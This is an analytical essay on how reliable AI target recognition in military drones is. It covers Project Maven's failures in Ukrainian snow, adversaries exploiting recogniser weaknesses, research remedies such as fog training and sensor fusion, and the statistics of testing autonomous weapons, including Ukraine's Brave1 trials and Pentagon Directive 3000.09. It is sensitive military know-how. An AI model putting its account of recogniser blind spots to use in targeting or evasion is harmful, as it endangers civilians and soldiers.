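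The other case is Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a reporter who has written a book about the programme, describes its early trials in Somalia. The software judged each video frame separately, so its markings flickered on and off. It also marked so many things that the analysts soon stopped using it. After adjustments, it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed.

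When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American analysts used Maven to look for Russian forces. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the software did not work well at first because nobody had adapted it to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks. Its developers had prepared it for wars in other climates against enemies with few armoured vehicles, so both the images and the mix of objects in them had changed. The software began to find vehicles after the Americans gathered more satellite pictures and had companies retrain it overnight, partly on pictures of the long Russian column heading for Kyiv.

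This suggests that snow had not simply hidden the vehicles, since retraining can only teach a network to use information that is still in the picture.

Snow remained a problem. According to figures that became public in 2024, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing which pictures the soldiers and the software examined, or how many false alarms each produced. But the corps was one of Maven's most experienced users and had little reason to make it look bad.

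The figures are now old, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 analysis, says that the system has improved dramatically since the corps's exercises of 2023 and 2024. But its evidence is about speed and staffing. In those exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. CSIS gives no newer figure for how often the software identifies an object correctly, so nobody can tell from public evidence how much of the gap in snow remains. The software it describes also has an easier job than choosing a target on board a drone, because people review its labels on a screen.

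Manson is more sceptical about recognition on the drones themselves. Developers adapted Maven's software from satellite images to drones and trained it on a large amount of data about Chinese warships. The software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson reports that the effort partly failed. She attributes this mainly to late deliveries, disputes between organisations and the difficulty of fitting the software to many types of drone. The failure is therefore weaker evidence about distribution shift than the Ukrainian episode.

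### Opponents who respond

In war, people have a strong reason to look and behave differently from what a recogniser's training pictures show. A driverless car also meets unfamiliar sights, such as snow or a new type of vehicle, but other drivers don't usually try to make it fail.

Soldiers have long hidden, used camouflage and moved at night. They can also add improvised armour to a vehicle until it no longer resembles the factory model, which changes the images the recogniser receives. Sending a different type of vehicle changes the mix of objects, and travelling in civilian vehicles changes what an appearance means, because a vehicle that looks civilian may be carrying soldiers. Civilians change their behaviour too. They may leave a town in convoys, drive without lights or cover their belongings with tarpaulins, and can then look more like an army than they did in peacetime.

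Average accuracy is a poor guide to how a recogniser will perform against an opponent who can choose the conditions in which to move. Suppose a recogniser detects 95 per cent of vehicles in each of nine kinds of conditions and 20 per cent in a tenth. If all ten are equally common, it detects 87.5 per cent on average. If an opponent discovers the weakness and moves only in the tenth kind, the recogniser will detect 20 per cent of the opponent's vehicles.

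Testing cannot anticipate every such change. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research in which Arthur Holland Michel argues that a battlefield will always vary more than the data developers use to build and check a system. Even in a sales demonstration by a military sensor company executive in October 2020, software that was supposed to distinguish military from civilian vehicles marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

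Soldiers who know that their software confuses trees with people can watch for that mistake, but they have no warning of an error that first occurs in battle. In the article's example, an infrared sensor detects the heat of several radiators close together, and the software reports them as people. The soldiers might not discover the error until after the attack.

A weapon's success can also change the distribution, even if the opponent does nothing. Suppose an army has 100 vehicles of a type that the recogniser detects 80 per cent of the time, and 100 of another type that it detects 20 per cent of the time. At first it detects half of the vehicles. If drones destroy every vehicle it detects, 20 of the easy type and 80 of the difficult type are left. On the next flight the recogniser detects only 32 per cent of them, although the software, the weather and the vehicles' appearance have not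 changed.

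## Do more data, more sensors or larger models cure the problem?

The most direct remedy for distribution shift is to train a recogniser on pictures from the conditions where it will be used, as the companies behind Maven did in Ukraine. Such pictures are often scarce, and before a war they may not exist. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes, ways to give the recogniser more information, and ways to stop it from acting when it is likely to be wrong.

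### Thermal pictures made from daylight ones

Thermal pictures taken from the air are hard to get, while daylight ones are plentiful. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, tested whether software could turn daylight pictures into thermal ones. They trained several image generators on about 24,700 pairs of daylight and thermal pictures, each pair showing the same scene from a drone. The best generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step, using the daylight picture to guide the layout. The layout stays the same, so the boxes people drew around vehicles in the daylight picture also fit the artificial thermal one.

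The researchers then applied the generator to daylight pictures from two collections it had not been trained on, and added the generated pictures to the training set of a vehicle detector. Kust4K resembles the generator's original training pictures. VTUAV comes from drones flying only 5 to 20 m up, while most of the original pictures were taken from 80 to 120 m. The table gives the detector's average precision (out of 100) on real thermal pictures, under a strict scoring rule that also counts how accurately it draws boxes.

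| Pictures added to the training set | Kust4K | VTUAV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Daylight pictures in colour | 57.1 | 30.1 |
| Daylight pictures in grey | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Artificial thermal pictures | 60.0 | 37.3 |
| Grey and artificial thermal pictures | 62.4 | 40.2 |
| Real thermal pictures | 67.5 | 52.3 |

On Kust4K, removing the colour from photographs helped almost as much as the generator. The detector had already learned how vehicles look in thermal pictures but lacked examples of the new viewpoints, sizes and backgrounds, which grey photographs supply. The generator helped more on VTUAV, but even combined with the grey photographs it closed only a little over half of the gap to real thermal data.

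A better generator may not close the rest of the gap. A daylight photograph of a parked lorry doesn't show whether the engine is warm or how long the sun has been on the road, so many different thermal pictures would fit it. The generator produces one that is plausible given its training pictures. When Eker and colleagues produced three versions of each picture, in the styles of the three original collections, the detector's score rose to 40.6 on VTUAV but did not improve on Kust4K. Another generator sometimes moved the vehicles, so the boxes marking them no longer fitted, and the detector did worse than with no added pictures. The researchers found this out by testing on real thermal pictures of the new places, and an army without such pictures would have trouble telling which generator had helped.

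The detector also had only one class, "vehicle". Telling a tank from a lorry in a thermal picture probably depends more on details of heat, which the generator has to invent.

### Learning from pictures without labels

Sometimes there are plenty of pictures from the new conditions, but nobody has labelled the vehicles in them. In the teacher-student method, a network trained on labelled clear pictures (the teacher) labels the objects in foggy ones. A second network (the student) then trains on the labels with high scores, treating them as correct. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, and the cycle repeats. As the teacher improves in fog, it can label more of the difficult pictures.

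The same cycle can reinforce mistakes. If the teacher labels a haystack as a lorry with a high score, the student learns to do so too, and the teacher's score for the next haystack goes up. A strict threshold keeps out many wrong labels, but it also keeps out most examples of rare classes, which tend to score lower. In *Teaching in adverse scenes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore gave each class its own threshold and adjusted it during training according to the average and spread of the scores. They also hid parts of what the network had extracted from foggy pictures and trained it to fill in the gaps, which needs no labels.

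Their detector learned to find cars, lorries and buses in clear drone pictures. On pictures with artificial haze, its average precision was 34.6 without adaptation and 66.9 with it. This version of the score accepts any box with at least half overlap, so it is more lenient than the one in the table above. Training that included filling in the gaps but used no teacher reached 59.5, so most of the gain did not depend on the teacher.

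The adapted detector scored 37.7 on 600 photographs of real fog, some of them with snow, and four rival methods scored between 35.5 and 37.3. Chen and colleagues give no score for the unadapted detector on these photographs, so it is unclear how much the adaptation helped. The test was also rather hard, because the detector had adapted to artificial haze and had never trained on the real photographs. But a weapon's detector would face the same difficulty if its makers could only simulate the conditions they expected.

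In one scene, none of the methods detected the buses, because snow lay on top of them. The detector also did badly on pictures taken from very low altitude, because its training pictures mostly showed vehicles from above. An attacking drone flies that low in its last seconds. A teacher model can only assign labels it already has, so if a new type of vehicle appears in the unlabelled pictures, the method may train the student model to label it as a known type.

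### Training in fog

Developers can also use a formula to add fog to clear, labelled pictures. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) compares two networks of the same design at ten levels of fog, one trained on clear pictures and the other on an equal mixture of clear and foggy ones. The camera was on the ground looking for drones in the sky, which is an easier background than a drone faces when looking for vehicles. The scores are average precision out of 100, under the strict rule.

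| Fog | Trained on clear pictures | Trained on clear and foggy pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| Level 1 (lightest) | 37.3 | 49.6 |
| Level 3 | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| Level 6 | 6.6 | 36.5 |
| Level 10 (heaviest) | 2.2 | 9.3 |

Fog training helped at every level, but it lowered the score under a clear sky by about 9 per cent. In clear pictures, the share of drones that the network found fell only from 91.9 to 89.6 per cent, but the share of its reports that were wrong nearly doubled, from 2.9 to 5.4 per cent. Fog training could therefore do more harm than good in a weapon that flies mostly in good weather.

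The heaviest fog left little for either network to find. If the researchers applied their formula to full-size frames, 1,920 pixels wide, the lightest fog left about 11 per cent of the contrast at the centre of the picture and the heaviest left about 0.2 per cent. At 0.2 per cent, a difference of 100 steps in brightness shrinks to a fifth of a step, and the picture stores only whole steps. The artificial fog thins towards the edges of the frame, which may be why the fog-trained network still found some drones at level 10. The effect of real fog depends on distance, but the collection contained no distances from which to calculate it.

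The test fog also came from the same formula, at the same ten levels, as the training fog, so the experiment measures how well a network can learn one kind of artificial fog. Given the drop that Chen and colleagues found between artificial haze and real fog, the gain may well be smaller outdoors.

### Adding a thermal camera

Because daylight and thermal cameras have different weaknesses, many designers combine the two (sensor fusion). But the cameras can't be in the same place, so their pictures don't line up. If they are 10 cm apart and each pixel covers one milliradian, an object 100 m away is shifted by one pixel between the two pictures and an object 20 m away by five, so no single correction works for both distances. Differences in the lenses and imperfect calibration add further errors.

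*HyperUAV* (Liang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls such pairs of pictures weakly aligned. Software that combines the pixels at the same position may add a vehicle's heat to the road beside it, and this error is most harmful when the vehicle is only a few pixels wide. The paper's detector, also called HyperUAV, compares each point in one picture with a small neighbourhood of points in the other and weights each neighbour by how similar and how close it is. If one neighbour clearly matches, it contributes most of the information. If all the neighbours match about equally well, the detector reduces the influence of the whole group.

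On DroneVehicle, a collection of 28,439 pairs of thermal and daylight pictures, HyperUAV scored 83.6 under the lenient rule. The best single-camera detectors in the comparison scored 70.8 on thermal pictures and 61.0 on daylight ones, but they are older designs, so the second camera doesn't explain the whole difference. The correction for weak alignment contributed less. A plain two-camera detector scored 80.9, compared with 82.9 for the small version of HyperUAV.

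Liang and colleagues also report results by weather and lighting for ATR-UMOD, a dataset with 11 vehicle types. PCDF is an earlier fusion method.

| Condition | PCDF | HyperUAV |
|---|---|---|
| Weather: cloudy | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| Weather: sunny | 60.1 | 64.7 |
| Weather: snowy | 53.4 | 56.0 |
| Weather: foggy | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Weather: night | 41.3 | 44.8 |
| Illumination: normal | 60.6 | 60.3 |
| Illumination: dim | 67.7 | 78.2 |
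| Illumination: near night | 48.1 | 47.6 |
| Illumination: night | 40.0 | 44.8 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because HyperUAV's score is an average over all 11 types, and a type that doesn't occur under some condition counts as zero. If only six types occurred in the foggy pictures, for example, a perfect detector would score 55. One therefore can't conclude from the scores that fog halves the detector's performance. The zeros may also be why HyperUAV seems to do better in dim light than in normal light. Comparing the two methods within a row is safer. HyperUAV was about six points better in fog, and no better in normal or near-night light.

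Adding sensors helps only to the extent that they fail independently. If two cameras each miss 20 per cent of targets, and their misses are independent, both miss the same target 4 per cent of the time. Now suppose conditions make both cameras useless one time in ten, and the rest of the time each independently misses one target in nine. Each camera still misses 20 per cent overall, but both miss the same target 11 per cent of the time. Dusk could cause such joint failures, because the light fades at around the time of the evening thermal crossover.

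Designers also have to decide what happens when the cameras disagree. Suppose each of two cameras independently detects 80 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of other objects. A weapon that accepts a report from either camera detects 96 per cent of targets, with a false alarm rate of about 2 per cent. If it requires reports from both, the false alarm rate falls to 0.01 per cent, but it detects only 64 per cent of targets. A trained network can find a better compromise than either rule.

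### Larger models

The large general models behind today's chatbots have learned from far more pictures than any military image-recognition system, so they might cope better with an unfamiliar scene. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of these models on 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

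The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times over, which takes 16 correct answers. The five best averaged 86 per cent.

If errors were random, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 61 per cent of the time. The real figure is higher because the best models tend to fail the same few questions on every try. Different models often failed the same questions too. In one group, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong. In such cases, a second model is a poor check on the first, just as a second camera is in fog too thick for either.

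Errors of visual perception made up 73 per cent of wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted. Longer reasoning helped little on visual questions. Cutting the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reduced its consistency score from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematical questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, found a similar weakness. Eight models all failed the same 16 per cent of its questions in each of three attempts, including 62 per cent of those about counting. Those figures predate the addition of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came first in 11 of 21 abilities.

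These results don't give an error rate for a narrow recogniser, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed and generated most of the pictures with AI. A detector trained on thousands of aerial pictures of vehicles has a much narrower task and may do better or worse. The results do count against the idea that a model can correct a perceptual mistake by reasoning, but they don't show that perception has stopped improving. On the visual questions, GPT-6 Astra had a consistency score of 74 per cent, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 90 per cent.

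### What a small aircraft can compute

Large models are far too big to run on a small drone. The small version of HyperUAV has 3.2 million weights. A general model with 100 billion weights needs 200 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, and the processors that run it draw far more power than a small aircraft can spare. The drone could send its pictures to a data centre instead, but it would then depend again on the radio link that onboard software is meant to replace.

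Processing speed also matters, because a drone flying at 30 metres per second travels 6 m while its computer spends a fifth of a second on one picture. The small version of HyperUAV needs 9.6 billion calculations for each pair of pictures, or about 290 billion a second at 30 pairs a second. The larger version needs more than three times as many, and scores 0.7 points higher on DroneVehicle and 2.7 points higher on ESCVehicle, a more varied collection. Liang and colleagues ran their experiments on a powerful desktop graphics card, so their results don't show how fast either version would run on a drone's computer.

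Shrinking images saves computation, and the networks in the fog study worked on frames a third of the original width. Doubling the width and height of those frames would take roughly four times the computation and require new training. When Levy Birkental and colleagues tested the network trained on clear images with images twice as wide as its training images, the share of small drones it found in clear weather fell from 94.7 to 91.7 per cent.

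Large models can still be useful on the ground before a flight. Eker and colleagues, for instance, used a general detector to draft the labels for VTUAV, then corrected them by hand. Training on such labels can improve the small network on the drone without adding computation in flight.

### Declining to act on unfamiliar pictures

A weapon could also abstain, declining to act when a picture looks too different from those its recogniser was trained on. To test this, researchers mix familiar and unfamiliar pictures, and the software scores how unfamiliar each one looks. One common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random unfamiliar picture scores higher than a random familiar one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Another measure, FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar pictures the software accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones.

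The simplest approach is to treat low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried this with 14 image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. On average, the classifiers accepted more than 60 per cent of the unfamiliar pictures as familiar. If a drone with such software passed 1,000 objects, 50 of them of unfamiliar kinds, it would reject about 48 of the 950 familiar objects and at most 20 of the unfamiliar ones. It would treat the other 30 or more unfamiliar objects as familiar.

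A classifier's confidence reflects only how the known classes compare with one another, so it doesn't reliably show whether an image is unfamiliar. An ordinary photograph that shows two known objects at once can produce low confidence. Pictures of striped patterns, which belonged to no known class, produced about as much confidence as familiar pictures.

Instead of relying on the network's confidence, software can look for unfamiliar objects by comparing the features the network extracts from a picture with those from its training set. But when Li and colleagues trained a network on aircraft, cats and lorries and tested this method on dogs, its AUROC was 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so it extracted similar features from both. Larger networks learn more features, but the number rises slowly with size. Even the largest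 network in the study, trained on pictures from across the internet, extracted such similar features from some familiar and unfamiliar pictures that no method using those features could have reached an AUROC of 0.95.

Developers can add a class for "anything else", but it works only for objects that resemble the examples in it. One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters, which are more like porcupines. Similarly, pictures of tractors might teach a military recogniser to reject a combine harvester, but probably not a burnt-out bus.

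*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that detectors may also ignore an unknown object altogether. The software then has no detection to reject.

Abstention also conflicts with some of the other remedies. Fog training is meant to make a network give the same answer with or without fog, and the better it works, the harder it is to tell from the network's output whether there is fog. Li and colleagues argue that the same problem applies to networks in general, because designers want them to ignore changes that don't affect the correct label. When they trained a network to be unsure about a wide range of strange pictures, its accuracy on altered pictures of known objects fell by more than 10 per cent.

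Even a perfect measure of unfamiliarity would not protect civilian look-alikes, because they would score as familiar. Opposing soldiers could also protect their vehicles by making them look strange enough that the weapon would not attack, and the weapon's users might respond by loosening the threshold or switching the safeguard off.

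## What can a test show before the weapon is used?

In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported a trial of drones that finish an attack without their pilot. The ministry ran it with Brave1, the state's defence innovation cluster, and seven companies took part. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly 2 km, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 m away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven companies passed and received recommendations for procurement.

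LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) reports that nobody had tested the technology on this scale under a single scenario before. Ukrainian forces were already using more than 70 types of system based on AI and machine vision, so most probably reached the front without a comparable trial.

The trial tested more than a test on stored pictures would, which measures only the recogniser, because the camera, tracker, guidance and aircraft had to work together against a real, moving vehicle. But it mainly tested terminal guidance. The ministry says a person still decides to strike, but it doesn't say whether the pilot marked the vehicle before letting go of the controls.

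### Two hits in three attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least two hits in three attempts is

```
3p²(1 − p) + p³
```

The table compares this rule with a stricter one, invented for the comparison, that requires 17 hits in 20 flights.

| True hit rate | Chance of 2 or more hits in 3 | Chance of 17 or more hits in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | almost 0 |
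| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 78% | 11% |
| 90% | 97% | 87% |

The Ukrainian rule rejects most products that hardly work, but it is a poor way to distinguish good products from mediocre ones. A test of twenty flights would distinguish them much better, but would require at least 17 more drones per company.

A perfect score in a few trials proves little. A system with a true hit rate of 37 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of hitting three times out of three, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence, three hits out of three rule out only rates below 37 per cent. A team that stops after two hits out of two can rule out only rates below 22 per cent.

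When six of seven products pass, the result is better evidence about the group than about any single product. If all seven had a true hit rate of 50 per cent, at least six would pass only about 6 per cent of the time. The typical product therefore probably hits more often than it misses under the trial's conditions, but a unit choosing among the six that passed still can't tell which is best.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine doesn't mention false alarms, civilian vehicles or bad weather. If the armoured vehicle was the only thing moving on the range, software that followed anything that moved could have passed. Ukraine does test drones under some difficult conditions. Odessa Journal's *A new type of FPV drone has been tested in Ukraine* describes another Brave1 trial, in which FPV drones from eight manufacturers flew up to 25 km and struck targets under several types of electronic warfare.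 Jamming can make a drone miss, but to find out whether it attacks the wrong thing, testers could put a civilian car on the range.

### Ruling out rare errors

A weapon that chooses its own targets needs a far lower error rate than a hit rate of 90 per cent would imply. Say a buyer insists that it mistake fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. An error-free test rules out p with 95 per cent confidence when that chance is no more than 5 per cent:

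```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,   which gives   n ≈ 3 / p
```

If a test of n independent trials produces no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 approximates −ln 0.05, and the rule is accurate when the error rate is small. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error, or about 4,700 if one error occurs.

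To be reasonably sure of passing, a system must have a true error rate far below the buyer's limit. Even with a rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of that limit, it would have a 63 per cent chance of making at least one error in 3,000 trials.

A limit of 1 in 1,000 is also not very strict. At that error rate, if a thousand drones each flew past 20 civilian vehicles, they would mistake a vehicle for a target about 20 times in total.

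Three thousand pictures are much easier to collect than three thousand flights, but a test of the recogniser on its own still needs independent trials. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on automatic target recognition from the optics society SPIE, notes that scorers usually count the same vehicle as a different target in every image where it appears. Thirty tractors photographed 100 times each would therefore count as 3,000 trials. If the recogniser nearly always treats one tractor the same way, those trials provide little more information than 30 would, and an error-free result shows only that the error rate is below about 10 per cent.

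### Covering the conditions

Even 3,000 independent trials support a conclusion only about the conditions they were run in. The SPIE chapter recommends sorting test data into bins, each with its own operating conditions, and warns that testers must define even "day" and "night" clearly.

Five conditions, such as light, weather, ground, viewing angle and nearby objects, with four levels each, give 4⁵ or 1,024 combinations. Running 3,000 trials for every combination would take about 3.1 million trials. Spreading 3,000 trials evenly across all the combinations leaves about three for each. If the recogniser is wrong 30 per cent of the time in one combination, there is a 34 per cent chance that three trials of it will show no error.

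Testers can use fewer bins by covering pairs of conditions. A well-chosen set of 16 bins is enough to pair every level of each condition with every level of every other at least once. The set would include dusk with snow, for instance, so it might expose a recogniser that fails whenever the two coincide. But it covers only a quarter of the possible combinations of three levels, so it would probably leave out dusk, snow and a steep viewing angle together.

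Ratches accepted that no test can sample every condition, so somebody has to decide which bins of test conditions matter. He described this choice as a regular source of conflict between government evaluators and the companies that develop the software. The conflict is understandable because a detection rate applies only to a particular algorithm, training set and test set. For the same software, a company can honestly report 95 per cent on its own pictures and an evaluator 60 per cent on others.

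### Advantages that have nothing to do with the software

Brave1 gave every company the same task, which makes their results easier to compare than figures from their own advertisements. The SPIE chapter explains why even a common test is never perfectly fair. One developer may also make the sensor, and can collect large amounts of data with it and tune the sensor and software to each other. Another may have influence over the test site, the targets or the performance requirements. A third may build the aircraft and have worked with its users for years, and some competitors have more time and money to prepare.

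Prior exposure to the test site can matter as much as any of these. A network trained on pictures of the range may learn its roads and bushes, as networks trained on the MSTAR radar images learned the grass around the vehicles. It would then do well in the trial by relying on cues that are absent at the front.

Reusing the same test pictures also inflates scores, even if nobody trains on them. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of its software, all with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, on the same 100 pictures. Chance alone moves each score up or down by about 3 percentage points. If the versions make their errors independently, the best will typically score about 95 per cent, and the company will submit that one. Real versions share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but only a fresh set of pictures is sure to remove it.

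Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that Ukraine has opened wartime battlefield data to British developers of AI drones. These data should be far more realistic than the images of civilian vehicles on American highways that university researchers once had to use. They could also make excellent test material if evaluators keep some of them back, preferably from later months and other parts of the front. If companies train on one part of a video and evaluators test on another part of it, the results will overstate the system's reliability.

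Scoring rules can also raise a result. The SPIE chapter describes "non-spec" targets, which a recogniser may miss without penalty because they are, for example, too far away, mostly hidden or under camouflage netting. Suppose 30 of 100 vehicles are non-spec, and a recogniser finds 6 of them and 63 of the other 70. Its official detection rate is 90 per cent, but it has found only 69 per cent of all the vehicles. The rule is fair to a developer who never promised to find hidden vehicles, but a commander who sees only the 90 per cent figure will expect the recogniser to find more vehicles than it does.

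The correct answers used to score a recogniser are partly a matter of opinion. Image analysts usually mark where the targets are, and they have to agree beforehand whether to count a wreck, a decoy or a tank on a transporter. If they count a burnt-out tank as a target, detecting it counts as a success in the test, even though attacking it in battle would waste a drone.

### Simulated scenes and deliberately hard ones

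Simulation makes trials cheap and lets testers stage scenes that would be dangerous or impossible on a range, such as an attack on an armoured vehicle in a street full of people. It is better at predicting how a drone responds to a gust of wind, which follows from fairly well understood physics, than how often a recogniser raises a false alarm. False alarms depend on all the odd objects in a real landscape, and a simulation contains only those that somebody thought to put in. Ratches warned that artificial noise can also differ from the noise of a real sensor.

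An error in a simulation is more informative than a success. Testers can try to reproduce the error on a test range with a real camera. Three thousand simulated flights without an error are mainly evidence that the software works in the simulator.

Testers can also choose cases they expect the recogniser to get wrong. Consider a recogniser that mistakes one old model of ambulance for an army lorry half of the time and makes no other errors. If one civilian vehicle in 1,000 is such an ambulance, the overall error rate is 1 in 2,000, well within the buyer's limit. A random test of 3,000 vehicles would include about three of these ambulances and would show no errors 22 per cent of the time. A test with 100 pictures of different ambulances of this model would expose the problem almost immediately.

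Testers can only include the hard cases they think of, such as an ambulance. Hard cases also give no direct estimate of the error rate in use, because they are much more common in the test than on the road. Testers therefore need a random sample to estimate the average error rate and a chosen sample to look for victims that the average would not reveal.

Opponents will look for hard cases too. Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the Pentagon in June how it was balancing rapid adoption with preventing foreign adversaries from using manipulation to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. A test can show how well a weapon resists such manipulation only if someone plays the enemy.

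### After the test

Some failures will appear only in use, so developers need a way to notice them. Counting errors is slow. If a recogniser's error rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent after the first snow, the next 20 cases still have a 36 per cent chance of including no error. Changes in the pictures are quicker to spot, because every frame provides data and nobody has to know the correct label. If half of the pictures have a white background and the test set had none, the old test result no longer applies, even if no error has occurred yet.

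The usual response is to retrain the network. Training adjusts weights throughout the network, so an update meant to improve recognition in snow can also change how the network classifies tractors in July. In the experiment by Levy Birkental and colleagues, fog training nearly doubled the share of wrong reports in clear weather. Strictly speaking, 3,000 error-free trials of the old version are therefore evidence only about that version.

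Developers can test an update without starting over by running the old and new versions on the same stored pictures and examining only those where the answers differ. If the answers differ for 40 of 3,000 pictures, people can check all 40 in an afternoon. They may find that the update corrected 30 errors and introduced 10, which is an improvement on average but may not be worthwhile if the 10 are all buses. The comparison can't reveal changes on objects that the stored pictures don't contain, and the pictures become slightly less trustworthy as a test each time developers use them to choose another update.

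When companies retrained Maven's software overnight for Ukraine, analysts could judge the new version by looking at its labels on a screen. If a weapon attacks without confirmation, no one can check its labels this way before it strikes.

### What the Pentagon requires

The United States has an unusually detailed public policy on testing such weapons. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), dates from 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), was last revised in January 2023. On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). No replacement appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force.

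Under that text, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be tested realistically, both during development and under operational conditions. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic surroundings and against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off the attack or request its operator's input. Decoys, jamming and unforeseen situations count as possible causes of failure, so a manufacturer can't dismiss an error by blaming the enemy.

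Under the directive, the standard depends on the possible consequences of an unintended attack, and one of the department's under secretaries oversees minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The directive doesn't specify an error rate or a number of trials. That flexibility is sensible for a policy that covers both missile defences on ships and small drones, but testers can't tell from the directive alone whether 30 or 3,000 trials are enough.

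Most weapons that select their own targets also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The main exceptions are certain supervised defensive systems and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Before fielding, the officials must verify the test results, a legal review, and arrangements to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, its incoming data and how people use it.

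A drone with terminal guidance does not normally need this senior review, because the directive classes it as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the individual target or a specific group of targets. "That column of tanks" would qualify as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" would not. The testing rules apply whether or not the review is required. A module like those in the Brave1 trial would need the review if it looked for any armoured vehicle by itself.

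The department's rules require developers to test any change made after the initial operational test, to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features. The weapon also needs a new senior review if a substantial change to its algorithms takes it beyond what officials approved, or if its mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. A weapon whose software has not changed could therefore need a new review because an army wants to move it from a desert to a snowy town. The department also wants proof that developers can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. Both demands are reasonable, but each quick correction creates a new version that developers must test.

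When there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. On paper, the waiver doesn't cover the separate section on testing, but it removes the review in which officials would check that the testing was good enough.

The White House memorandum tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also calls for rigorous testing, standard test methods and, if Congress provides the money, a test range for AI. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. Few of the recognisers in published experiments would meet that definition if it were applied strictly.

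### Can the front serve as the test?

People who buy weapons in wartime can reasonably object that soldiers die while evaluators collect their 3,000 trials, and that the enemy has changed its vehicles and tactics by the time the report is ready. Weapons at the front also meet weather, damage and deception that no test range can match. Ukraine uses battlefield results to decide what to buy. The Odessa Journal reports its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that 80 per cent of resources go to solutions that have proved effective according to battlefield data, and 20 per cent to new technology.

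For terminal guidance, a quick trial to exclude the worst products, followed by careful records from the front, is a reasonable way to buy modules. A person has chosen the target, a failure usually means a lost drone, and the unit can often see from video whether the drone hit. A few hundred recorded attacks in real mud and smoke would give a much better estimate of a product's hit rate than three attempts on a range. The tracker could still jump to another vehicle and endanger people near the target, so units would have to record those cases too.

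The reply is much weaker for autonomous target selection, where the important error is an attack on the wrong object. Units have good reason to count destroyed tanks, but less reason, and often no means, to find out who was in a burning lorry behind enemy lines. Suppose 1 per cent of a weapon's attacks hit the wrong object, and only one in ten of those errors comes to light. On average, the weapon would make about 1,000 attacks, ten of them wrong, before anybody learned of the first mistake, and until then its record would look perfect. This kind of test also endangers people who have not agreed to take part in it.

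The Brave1 trial could have included a few parked civilian cars and a tractor, and had one of them driven around, without adding much time, so the need for speed doesn't explain every omission. A few attempts can expose a very high error rate, though they can't establish a low one. If a system picked the wrong vehicle half of the time, three attempts would include at least one error in seven cases out of eight.

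Testers can also run a recogniser at the front on drones that people still fly. The software records which objects it would have attacked, while the pilot makes the actual decision. Analysts can then study every disagreement, though the pilot may be the one who was wrong. Pilots also tend to fly where they already expect targets, so the recordings would contain too few ordinary roads and farmyards. Reconnaissance flights over such places could fill part of the gap, and a false alarm during these flights would harm no one.

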